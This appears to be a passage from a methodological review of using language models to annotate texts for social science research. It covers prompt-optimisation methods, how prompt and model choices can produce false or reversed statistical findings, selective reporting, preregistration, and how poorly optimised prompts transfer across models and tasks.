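By contrast, GEPA raised the financial analysis score from 0.704 to 0.844 with GPT-6, though it gained only 0.002 with Qwen3.8-Flash. Part of the new GPT-6 prompt reproduced the scoring rules, including a template for the summary. GEPA had inferred these rules from feedback on failed answers. When Yang and Li deleted that part, the score fell to 0.809. They attribute the remaining gain of about 0.105 to better task instructions, such as the order of the calculations. This result needs repeating because it comes from one search scored on a small held-out set.

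Yang and Li explain the mixed results by headroom, the room for improvement that a task leaves. They distinguish three kinds according to what the model lacks:

- knowledge, when the model does not know the facts or methods it needs
- physical capacity, when its answer or input gets cut off
- protocol, when it misunderstands the instructions or uses the wrong format.

The researchers argue that better prompts reduce only protocol errors. On very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, every method they tried got two or three of 30 right. On 190 graduate-level science questions, five methods scored between 85% and 87%, and GEPA rejected every revision it tried in 28 rounds. When the researchers limited answers to 150 tokens, every method got the minimum score.

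"Missing knowledge" is too broad a category for annotation because it includes things a prompt can supply. For example, the model lacks a coding team's rule for labelling defence subsidies, but one sentence in the prompt can state it.

### A simple search as a control

Optimisers combine several ideas, so one cannot tell from a gain which of them mattered. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) isolates the simplest idea in a search that serves as a control for newer optimisers. A language model writes prompts from a few random examples, and the search keeps the prompt with the best validation score, without analysing errors or revising earlier attempts. This works much like APE, the method of Zhou and colleagues.

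The table shows accuracy in percent with GPT-4.1 mini.

| Task | Plain | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Simple search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| Checking claims against several documents (HoVer) | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 48.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| Removing private details from requests (PUPA) | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
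| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 40.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench) | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Average | 50.2 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Average runs per task | n/a | 3,936 | 3,936 | 1,761 |
| Average cost per task | $0.43 | $10.84 | $11.34 | $7.70 |

GEPA and the simple search tied on average only after Chen repeated the simple search on HoVer. The first attempt used 620 runs and scored 45.7%, which would have made the simple search's average 59.6%. Because that score was weak, Chen gave the simple search about as many runs as GEPA and reported the new score. GEPA still had a clear lead on HotpotQA and LiveBench, where reading the model's errors may help locate a faulty step. Most figures come from single searches, so differences of a point or two mean little.

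Chen made a second comparison with StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Removing the training changed average accuracy on a set of classification tasks from 76.7% to 77.1% and cut the cost by about two-thirds. The runs without training took slightly longer but used a cheaper graphics card. On general-knowledge questions, training raised accuracy by 1.8 points.

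An experiment in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) also suggests that trying many prompts helps. Checking candidates on validation data helped significantly when the software had five new versions to choose from, but not when it had one. Having more chances to find a good revision apparently mattered more than rejecting bad ones.

Trying more prompts also makes it more likely that the winner scored well by luck. On LiveBench, tripling the number of runs raised Chen's validation score and lowered the test score. On IFBench, the winning prompt scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test. Luck can explain only part of this 45-point gap. The search tried 20 prompts on 30 items, and if all the prompts were about 50% accurate, the best would score only about 17 points too high. The validation items were probably also easier than the test items.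 A researcher can avoid this difference in difficulty by splitting her labelled speeches at random into validation and test sets.

### Where the gains held up

Chen's results partly support the optimisers' developers by showing real gains on new items. GEPA gained 10.9 points over the plain prompts with GPT-4.1 mini, close to the 12.2 points that Agrawal and colleagues reported for the same benchmarks.

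In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) found larger gains where the starting prompt scored low. They ran the optimisers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on Claude Haiku 4.5. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%. On IFEval, an instruction-following test where the starting prompt already scored 90.8%, no optimiser changed the average by more than a point.

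The optimised prompts that improved HotpotQA scores also led the model to reason before answering, although most still contained the starting prompt's instruction to return only a JSON object. Under a limit of 200 tokens, between 14% and 47% of responses ended before the answer appeared. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens removed the problem and increased the share of exact matches to between 55% and 64%. Anyone who adopts an optimised prompt should therefore check the length and format of the raw answers as well as the score.

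Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, tested six prompt-optimisation methods on four tasks with a Claude Haiku model, running each combination three times. The optimised prompt scored below the plain one in 49% of the 72 runs, as one would expect if optimisation usually made no difference. On one task, however, all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation works when a task's scoring favours a format that the model can produce but does not use by default.

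Optimising prompts often helps stronger models less. On the five-grade sentiment task, *SPLICE* reports plain-prompt scores of 44.6% for Gemma 3 27B and 56.0% for DeepSeek V3.2. Nearly all the published optimisers reached 53% to 57% with either model, so they helped Gemma considerably but hardly helped DeepSeek. GEPA's result with GPT-6 is an exception to this pattern. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the effect of optimisation differed enough between models to change their ranking.

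*CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for prompt search in annotation. Two trained coders used a codebook on self-disclosure to label messages that people had sent to AI companions. With a prompt generated from that codebook, GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the first coder on 58.5% of held-out labels, averaged over four questions. The prompt optimisers GEPA and MIPROv2 each raised agreement to about 74%, over three searches per question. The starting prompt already contained the codebook, so better formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

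Much of the gain came from fitting the prompt to one coder's habits. The two coders agreed on how intimate a message was only 35% of the time. Yuan and colleagues used their own optimiser to fit a separate prompt to each coder's labels for this question, then tested both prompts against both coders' labels.

| Labels used in the search | Agreement with first coder | Agreement with second coder |
|---|---|---|
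| First coder's | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| Second coder's | 51.4% | 71.4% |

The test had only 35 messages, but the differences are large. Software can't determine which coder is right, so a team should settle disagreements between coders before it starts a search. It also can't easily find a coder's unwritten rules without human labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), the automatic methods tested without expert labels did not improve on the initial codebook.

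For the researcher with 400 labelled speeches, an error audit like Tai and Li's is a sensible first step. If the audit finds scattered errors or doubtful labels but no missing rules, any gain from a prompt search will probably be due to chance. Suppose she searches on 200 speeches and tests on the other 200, and the new prompt changes whether the label is correct on 15% of the test speeches. The margin of error for the difference in accuracy is then about 5 points. A gain like the one for the first coder would be obvious, but she could not distinguish a gain of 3 points from none.

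## How the choice of prompt changes statistical conclusions

Researchers often label texts to compare groups, such as two parties or two decades. As the earlier example of ten texts showed, two equally accurate prompts can give different results for the same comparison. A difference between groups can also be statistically significant with one prompt but not with the other.

### Two prompts, two findings

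Suppose a researcher has 2,000 speeches from each of two parties, and 30% of each party's speeches criticise the courts. With either prompt A or prompt B, the model finds 90% of these speeches, or 540 of the 600 in each party. The prompts differ in how many of each party's other 1,400 speeches the model flags by mistake.

| | Prompt A, first party | Prompt A, second party | Prompt B, each party |
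|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 (5%) | 140 (10%) | 98 (7%) |
| Reported share | 30.5% | 34.0% | 31.9% |

Prompts A and B are almost equally accurate, at 91.8% and 92.1%, but only prompt A produces a gap between the parties. The gap is 3.5 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.02. This means that if the parties did not differ, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

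Labelling more speeches would make the false finding look stronger. With 20,000 speeches per party and the same error rates, the gap would still be 3.5 percentage points, but the p-value would fall below one in a trillion. An ordinary accuracy check could also miss the problem. If the researcher read 200 speeches from each party, she would expect to find about 7 wrongly flagged speeches in the first party and 14 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11).

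Errors that are equally common in both groups instead make real differences look smaller. Under prompt B, the reported gap is only 83% of the true one (the 90% true-positive rate minus the 7% false-positive rate). If the true shares were 30% and 33%, correct labels would give a p-value of about 0.04 and prompt B's labels about 0.09, so a researcher using the usual 0.05 threshold would miss a real difference.

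Camuffo and colleagues warn that even 95% accuracy offers no protection if the errors are related to the variables under study.

Prompts can also differ by much more than A and B do. In one test from *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model judged whether texts were against abortion. It labelled 37.1% of them as against when the prompt emphasised safety and 53.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The true share was 67.5%, so both estimates were far too low.

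### Wrong conclusions in 37 annotation tasks

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets of texts such as party manifestos, tweets, news articles and survey answers. Eighteen models, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, labelled the texts at temperature zero. Each task had five to seven prompts, taken from earlier studies, written from the original coding guidelines or paraphrased by another model. This produced 13 million labels.

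The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each of which compared how common a label was in two groups of texts. One example is whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran every test once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and treated the human result as correct. They distinguish four kinds of error:

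- Type I: the model's labels give a significant difference, but the human labels do not.
- Type II: the human labels give a significant difference, but the model's labels do not.
- Type S (for sign): both differences are significant, but they point in opposite directions.
- Type M (for magnitude): both are significant and point in the same direction, but their sizes differ.

Prompt A's false gap is a Type I error, and prompt B's missed gap is a Type II error. Baumann and colleagues combine the first three rates into an overall risk:

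risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) ÷ 2

The Type I rate covers only hypotheses for which the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates cover only hypotheses for which the labels do show one. The risk is therefore the share of a researcher's conclusions that would be wrong if half of her hypotheses were of each kind. The table gives the rates in percent for some of the models, averaged over tasks.

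| Source of labels | Type I | Type II | Type S | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The risk ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest model, which did barely better than random labels. Larger models missed fewer real differences and got the direction of fewer wrong, but they produced about as many false positives as the smallest one. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 40% on average (a Type M error).

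The risk of a wrong conclusion varied widely between tasks. For GPT-4o, it was 2% for detecting humour and over 40% for several tasks about ideology or the framing of an issue. Higher accuracy generally went with lower risk but did not guarantee it. On one task about children's essays, some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

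### Searching for a desired result

The overall risk applies to an honest researcher who picks one reasonable model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues also asked what a dishonest researcher could achieve by trying many combinations and reporting only one. For each hypothesis, they checked whether any combination gave a particular wrong answer. The last column of the table is stricter and counts a wrong answer only if at least two prompts for the same model give it.

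| Wrong conclusion | All 18 models | Seven best models | Seven best, at least two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% |
| No difference where the human labels show one | 98.1% | 68.1% | 61.4% |
| A difference in the opposite direction | 68.1% | 19.9% | 13.3% |

Readers who accept only results from good models can therefore avoid most reversals but not most false positives. Requiring a second prompt that confirms the result helps only a little, because someone who has tried five prompts can choose which two to report.

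Baumann and colleagues overstate the role of paraphrasing when they conclude that a few paraphrases are enough to make virtually anything look significant. These figures are for a researcher who can also switch models, so none of them shows what she could achieve by rewording the prompt for a single model.

### Small average effects and large individual ones

Another result from the same study seems to contradict this one. When Baumann and colleagues ran a regression to predict which of 1.4 million tests would give a wrong conclusion, prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance. This does not necessarily mean that prompts hardly matter.

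The two results concern different questions. Suppose a researcher tests ten false hypotheses. Prompt A gives false positives on hypotheses 1 to 3, and prompt B gives them on hypotheses 4 to 6. Both prompts have a false-positive rate of 30%, so in a regression, the choice of prompt would not help predict whether a result is wrong. But if she can pick a prompt for each hypothesis after seeing the results, she can get false positives on six of the ten. A third prompt with false positives on hypotheses 7 to 9 would raise this to nine.

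The regression was also a poor test of wording because it described each prompt by only two features, whether it contained demonstrations and whether it was short or detailed. It treated two paraphrases with the same features as the same prompt, so any difference in their results counted as unexplained variation.

The regression also held accuracy constant, so if a better prompt prevents a wrong conclusion by making the labels more accurate, that benefit is counted as an effect of accuracy rather than of the prompt. This matters because the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points in F1 score on average.

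All the predictors together explained only 15% of the variance. The two prompt features accounted for 0.11% of that 15%, or less than 0.02% of the total. Adding demonstrations lowered the risk by 0.3 percentage points with accuracy held constant. Short prompts had a slightly lower risk than detailed ones in this regression, although Baumann and colleagues recommend detailed prompts.

Given the less-than-1% figure, adding demonstrations or detail to a prompt will not make a researcher's conclusion more reliable unless it also makes the labels more accurate. A different prompt could still have led her to a different conclusion.

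### Human labels and corrected estimates

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce these risks. The simplest was to ignore the model and analyse only a random sample of human-labelled texts. With 100 such texts, the Type I rate was about 10%. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones and leaving the rest uncorrected gave a Type I rate of 30% to 38%.

The low Type I error rate for 100 human labels is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small sample rarely gives a significant result, whether or not there is a real difference. Random labels had an even lower Type I error rate, at 8%, but missed 93% of the real differences.

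The overall risk is a fairer measure, and it fell to about 20% with 1,000 human labels and no model. However, the comparison favoured human labels, because the same labels defined the correct conclusion and a sample could make up as much as 70% of a dataset. For example, 1,000 labels cover half of a dataset of 2,000 texts, whereas 400 labels cover 4% of a dataset of 10,000 speeches.

Two of the methods, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, corrected the estimate for the model's errors. Confidence-driven inference has people label more of the texts on which the model is likely to be wrong, and adjusts how much weight the model's labels get. Both methods greatly reduced false positives, and confidence-driven inference brought them down to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But the share of real differences they missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than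 with the uncorrected mixture. Much of that increase came from accounting for the model's errors in the intervals, which the uncorrected tests did not do.

On average, design-based supervised learning did slightly worse than the human labels alone. In the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card finds this surprising, because in theory such corrections should tend to do better than the human labels they use. He suspects a few unusual cases may be distorting the average. Weak models could also be responsible, as in the earlier case of a prompt with 30% wrong labels.

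### Doubts about the 31% figure

The 31% figure may not match the risk in a real project, partly because the study measures whether a result crosses the threshold for significance. Two nearly identical estimates can fall on either side of that threshold. The Type I rate approached 70% for hypotheses whose p-value under the human labels was just above 0.05. Card argues that this is due more to the fragility of a fixed threshold than to language models.

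Baumann and colleagues checked for borderline cases by testing whether the two estimates differed significantly from each other. They did in only 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, so the rest may include many borderline cases. The estimates also differed significantly in 21% to 28% of the correct conclusions, so counting only wrong conclusions misses some errors in effect size.

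The choice of hypotheses is another weakness of the study. About half compared groups from the original data, such as male and female authors. Most of the others split the texts by length or by whether they contained a certain word. Card notes that a text's length and words can directly influence the model's label, in which case errors are likely to differ between the groups, as they do under prompt A. He would have liked a separate analysis of the study's random splits, where there is no real difference between groups, so any excess of false positives must come from the procedure.

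Every comparison was between two groups and used two labels, and the researchers converted tasks with more categories into yes-or-no questions. A regression with several variables could be either more or less vulnerable to the choice of prompt than these comparisons.

They also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed. This makes it safer to treat the human labels as correct, but it leaves out the texts on which Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree most. It also weakens the study's finding that human agreement on a task does not predict the risk, because after the filtering most tasks with a known alpha had an alpha of 1, which left little variation to compare.

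The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and they could not reason before choosing a label because each answer was limited to 20 tokens. Stronger models with better prompts would probably make fewer errors, although the false-positive rate was only slightly lower for the largest models than for the smallest.

### Reversed results with 2026 models

*The signal is the ceiling* (2026) summarises a parallel project in which Yang and colleagues repeated the labelling for 14 published studies with different models. Pairs of models agreed only moderately, with alphas from 0.16 to 0.69, and the choice of model sometimes changed which results were significant. Card describes most of the estimates as clustered, with some extreme outliers. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) similarly argues that choosing a model means choosing a pattern of errors.

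Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, provide the closest test with newer models. They used GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-mini, Gemma 4, Llama 4 and a Mistral model, each with and without demonstrations, for a total of ten combinations. On three datasets, they ran the same regressions with human labels and with each model's labels.

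The first dataset contains tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled as civil or uncivil. With the human labels, Republicans were slightly less uncivil than Democrats, after adjusting for chamber and gender. With the models' labels, Republicans were more uncivil in all ten combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them.

On the other two datasets, the choice of model changed the size of the effect more than its direction. For newspaper articles about political threats, GPT-5.5 with demonstrations came close to the human estimate, while several other combinations of model and prompt gave estimates that were too high or too low. For attack advertising in election campaigns, the best models matched the human estimate and others overestimated the effect.

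Without demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-5.5-mini mislabelled 48% of the tweets and was the worst of the ten combinations. Adding demonstrations made it the best of the ten, but the estimated party difference had the wrong sign with both prompts.

The researchers would not have noticed the problem by trying several models, because the models made many of the same mistakes. In an average pair, both models mislabelled 52% of the tweets that at least one of them mislabelled. If their errors had been unrelated, this figure would have been about 13%.

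A researcher who used the models' labels would have reported the opposite of what the study found using human labels, though the human labels may not be the only defensible ones for a concept like incivility.

After correction with human labels, all the estimates were within about 0.02 of the full human result. The table gives the width of the 95% confidence interval for the party difference when people had labelled a random 10% of the tweets.

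| Labels used | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.25 |
| Human labels and the best combination, corrected | 0.30 |
| Human labels and the worst combination, corrected | 0.46 |
| Human labels and three open models combined, corrected | about 0.25 |

Better prompting therefore made the corrected estimate more precise. But even the best combination gave a wider interval than the human labels alone, which supports the result that puzzled Card. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend combining several models, but on this dataset that only matched the precision of using the human labels alone. Card reports that Yang and colleagues found most studies need around 800 to 1,000 human labels before design-based supervised learning is worthwhile.

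Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also got an accurate, narrow estimate from RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, without any correction. They trained it on nine-tenths of the human labels at a time and used it to predict the rest. A researcher with that many human labels would have little reason to use a model unless she had many more texts to label.

### Selective reporting

When a researcher tries several prompts and publishes one result, readers can't know what the others showed. In the example of the two parties, she could run both prompts and report only A. Anyone who reran prompt A would get the same gap, so the finding would appear reproducible.

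This can also happen without bad intent. A researcher who expects a difference may keep revising her prompt after a null result and stop after a significant one, believing that she has fixed a faulty instruction. Few published guidelines would prevent this. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models for annotation and related tasks, and 48 of the 85 that recommended using the models did not address validation.

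The usual remedy is to disclose more. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask authors to publish the full final prompt, the number of repeated runs and a summary of the variants they tried. Baumann and colleagues ask them to report the results of every combination they tested. Some researchers propose a multiverse analysis, which reports the estimates from all reasonable choices. Card doubts that anyone can list all the reasonable prompts, and running them could be very expensive. Disclosure also relies on authors' honesty, since nobody else can see the prompts they tried and discarded.

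### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration means publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data. It normally works because the researcher cannot yet know which choices would give her the result she wants. But when the texts and the model are already available, she could run the whole study first and then register the prompt that gave her that result.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this:

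1. Develop the prompt and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, along with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to be released.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The registered plan includes the exact prompt, the settings, the statistical test and how to handle invalid answers. The rule for eligible models can require a minimum benchmark score, so that the researcher does not have to use a poor model. In the ten months that Thomas and colleagues examined, the average wait for a new model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI would have been about two weeks.

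They tested the idea with 20 models from 2025 and 2026 and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, the models looked for AI-written text in 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the second, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days chosen so that neither day tended to be lower. A combination counted as a false finding if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

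With the next model, 17 of 23 false findings (74%) disappeared on the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) on the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure by registering the experiment before the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding with the previous model did not produce one with Grok 4.20.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks. A coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts, so if 53 heads counted as a finding, it would disappear on the next attempt about 69% of the time. This is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed. At their sample size, the second day would have to win 59% of the pairs to reach conventional significance, and only two results reached that threshold, both from the same model.

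Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, whatever the prompt. When it received ten at once, it labelled 11% to 13% as AI-written. A researcher who sent reviews in batches to save money could therefore have reported a false finding. The five models released after Grok 4.20 each labelled fewer than 3% of the reviews as AI-written with every combination of prompt and batch size, so this error may be becoming rarer.

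False findings on the reviews also carried over from one model to the next more often than chance would suggest. Six of the 23 (26%) did, whereas only about 12% of all usable combinations produced a false finding. A prompt that produces a false finding with one model is apparently more likely to produce one with the next.

Waiting for a new model therefore helps most against errors peculiar to one model. It probably would not have prevented the reversed result for the congressional tweets, because all ten combinations produced that error and a new model might well have too. The researcher also needs human labels for tweets from both parties in that case. She should register her plan for sampling those tweets and correcting the estimate before she sees either result.

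## Whether results carry over to other datasets, models and users' background information

Statistical corrections and preregistration make a conclusion about one collection of texts more reliable. Many published claims are broader, for example that a certain technique improves annotation or that a pipeline is robust to rewording. These claims cover datasets, models and users that nobody has tested, so they need a different kind of evidence.

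### Many texts from a few datasets

The datasets, prompts, subject areas, models and pieces of background information in a study are samples of those people might use, just as 400 labelled speeches are a sample of 10,000. A study with 10,000 texts from three datasets can measure a prompt's effect on those three precisely, but its sample of datasets is only three.

Suppose a study compares a new prompt with an old one on D datasets with n texts each, and averages the gains in accuracy. If the true gain differs between datasets, the variance of the average is

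variance between datasets/D + variance between texts/(D × n)

Labelling more texts per dataset reduces only the error from sampling texts, not the variation in the true gain between datasets. Suppose the true gain in accuracy from a new prompt has a standard deviation of 4 points between datasets, and the prompt changes whether the label is correct on 16% of the texts. If each text counts as +1 when its label becomes correct, −1 when it becomes wrong and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation between texts is about 40 points.

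| Datasets | Texts per dataset | Total texts | Standard error (points) | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,333 | 10,000 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 33,333 | 100,000 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 333 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Collecting ten times as many texts from the same three datasets barely changes the margin of error, while using 3,000 texts from 30 datasets cuts it to a fifth. The margin for three datasets is wide partly because three results give a poor estimate of how much datasets differ, so it has to be 4.3 standard errors instead of about 2. A researcher who pooled all 10,000 texts and ignored which dataset each came from would report a margin of only 0.8 points.

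Krazius and colleagues compared prompts on six datasets with 1,200 texts in total. Prompts with retrieved examples produced 46 more correct answers than the plain prompt, an average gain of 3.8 points. But results on individual datasets ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 11.5. Treating the six datasets as a sample gives a 95% interval for the average gain of about −1.8 to +9.5 points, so the gain might not hold for datasets in general.

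Even if a new prompt's average gain were known exactly, the prompt could still lower accuracy on the next dataset. If the average gain is 3 points, the standard deviation between datasets is 4, and gains are normally distributed, the new prompt lowers accuracy on roughly 23% of datasets.

The formula also assumes that the datasets are a random sample, but researchers mostly use public ones that are easy to obtain and score. The same reasoning applies to models. Testing three versions from one developer probably provides less evidence about other models than testing three from different developers. Camuffo and colleagues base their account of annotation errors partly on generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that splits the variation in a score among sources such as raters, questions and occasions.

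### Optimised prompts on other models

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* reports the broadest test of whether a prompt suits more than one model. The researchers ran six optimisers, including GEPA and MIPROv2, on eight models, starting every search from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. They used 559 puzzles for the searches and another 559 for testing, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move of the reference solution. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

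| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | Worst optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.7 (prompt unchanged) | 23.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | 28.9 |

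Average accuracy rose in 25 of the 47 combinations of optimiser and model that the researchers could run, and fell in 16. The same optimiser could help one model and harm another. For instance, one that only adds worked examples raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score by 6.1 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by 8.5.

The researchers then tested the best prompt for each of seven models, unchanged, on the other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 prompt-model pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, raised accuracy on all seven other models. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles, more than with any prompt optimised for DeepSeek itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt lowered accuracy on five of the other seven models. A large gain on one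 model is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will help another.

Many of these changes are small. Jev's prompt improved the other models by 0.18 to 3.10 points, and 0.18 points equals one puzzle. The 49 pairs share seven prompts and one set of puzzles, so they count as far fewer than 49 independent tests. Because the researchers picked each prompt by its score on the test puzzles, some prompts may work better on those puzzles than on others.

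Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026), in *APO-DD*, studied a task closer to text analysis, in which the model has to identify which messages in a busy group chat belong to the same conversation. They adapted GEPA to revise two parts of the prompt, the task instruction and the layout of the chat messages. They optimised either part alone or both together for Qwen3.5-9B, with four ways of posing the question.

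On 5,000 messages from a technical support channel, the best optimised prompt averaged 68.7 across seven measures, compared with 57.5 for the best handwritten prompt. It also came first on two other chat datasets without further optimisation, but its lead over the best handwritten prompt shrank from 11.2 points to about 5 on chats about other topics and about 1 on chats from Slack, a workplace messaging service. On the chats about other topics, a minimal prompt with no optimisation scored 66.8 when the question was posed differently, only 1.1 points below the optimised prompt.

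Changing the model made more difference. Optimising the layout had helped Qwen3.5-9B with all four ways of posing the question, but when Takada and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemma 4 12B, most of the prompts with an optimised layout did worse than the minimal starting prompt. The prompts with optimised instructions beat it in three of the four cases, and in the fourth the search had left the prompt unchanged.

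One plausible reason is that an instruction such as "check whether these two people have already been talking" describes the task, which is the same for any model, while a layout may suit the way one model processes text, like the formats Sclar and colleagues tested. However, Takada and colleagues ran only one search per setting, so another search might have produced a layout that transferred better.

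### Optimised prompts on other tasks

A prompt optimised for one task can also fail to help the same model on a slightly different task. In the chess study, three models played from ten starting positions against Stockfish, a strong chess program, using either the original prompt or the one optimised on puzzles. With the optimised prompt, the average gap in quality between a model's move and Stockfish's choice shrank only slightly for all three models, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

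A few disastrous moves probably dominate the averages, which makes them an insensitive measure here. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median loss fell from 0.47 to 0.33 pawns, and Qwen3.8 27B's fell from 0.71 to 0.48. Stockfish checkmated DeepSeek in six of 30 games, down from nine, and Qwen in nine, down from 14. The improvement may be real, but 30 games per prompt were too few to establish it.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for kinds of edit that help on one type of task but harm another. They collected 2,095 consecutive prompt revisions by MIPROv2 across five models and 11 benchmarks, and recorded how much each one changed accuracy. GPT-4o scored every prompt on features such as clarity and redundancy. In a separate analysis, a program searched the inserted text for typical phrases such as "make sure to" or "be concise".

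Optimisers tend to make certain edits in certain situations, so simply comparing revisions with and without an edit would be misleading. For example, if an optimiser adds warnings mainly to failing prompts, warnings will look harmful or helpful for reasons unrelated to their content. Gong and Wen therefore estimated how likely each kind of edit was, given the previous prompt's length, number of demonstrations and room for improvement. They then weighted the revisions so that those with and without the edit were comparable in these respects.

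Four associations survived a statistical correction for the number of tests.

| Change to the prompt | Type of task | Associated change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Step-by-step procedures | −6.0 |
| More requests to monitor one's own reasoning | Step-by-step procedures | +6.2 |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

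Some kinds of edit were associated with higher scores on some tasks and lower scores on others. More redundant information was associated with a gain of 3.2 points on commonsense questions, although this result was not statistically significant after the correction. If these differences are real, an optimiser that learns a successful style of editing on one benchmark may lower scores on another.

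The evidence for any particular edit is weak. Optimisers usually change several things at once, and the weighting cannot account for everything that led to an edit. Models already got 97% of the mathematics problems right before optimisation, so edits had far more room to lower that score than to raise it. The mathematics result comes mainly from one dataset, MultiArith, where reminders were associated with a loss of 27.7 points before weighting, compared with 1.9 points on GSM8K. Two datasets are too few to support a claim about mathematics in general.

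Gong and Wen also present word count as a check on GPT-4o's ratings of redundant information. On step-by-step procedures, however, longer prompts were associated with higher accuracy and more redundant prompts with lower accuracy. Both results could be true, since length and redundancy differ, but the word counts don't confirm the ratings here. Another 17,708 revisions by TextGrad and GEPA showed some of the same patterns in word count, without the weighting.

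### Prompts that accumulate narrow rules

A different explanation for poor transfer is that optimised prompts fill up with rules for special cases. In a counting task, "list each item before giving the total" helps with nearly every question, whereas "count tomatoes as vegetables" helps only when tomatoes appear. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, describe the resulting waste as

inefficiency = length of the prompt × (1 − average scope of its rules)

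A rule's scope, from 0 to 1, is how widely it applies across the inputs the prompt should handle. A prompt of 400 tokens with an average scope of 0.3 has an inefficiency of 280, while one of 100 tokens with a scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 10. Fu and colleagues do not calculate inefficiency in practice, because nobody can measure scope directly. Instead, their software uses a language model to discard corrections that seem tied to single examples, favour those that recur, and rewrite the prompt when it becomes longer or narrower.

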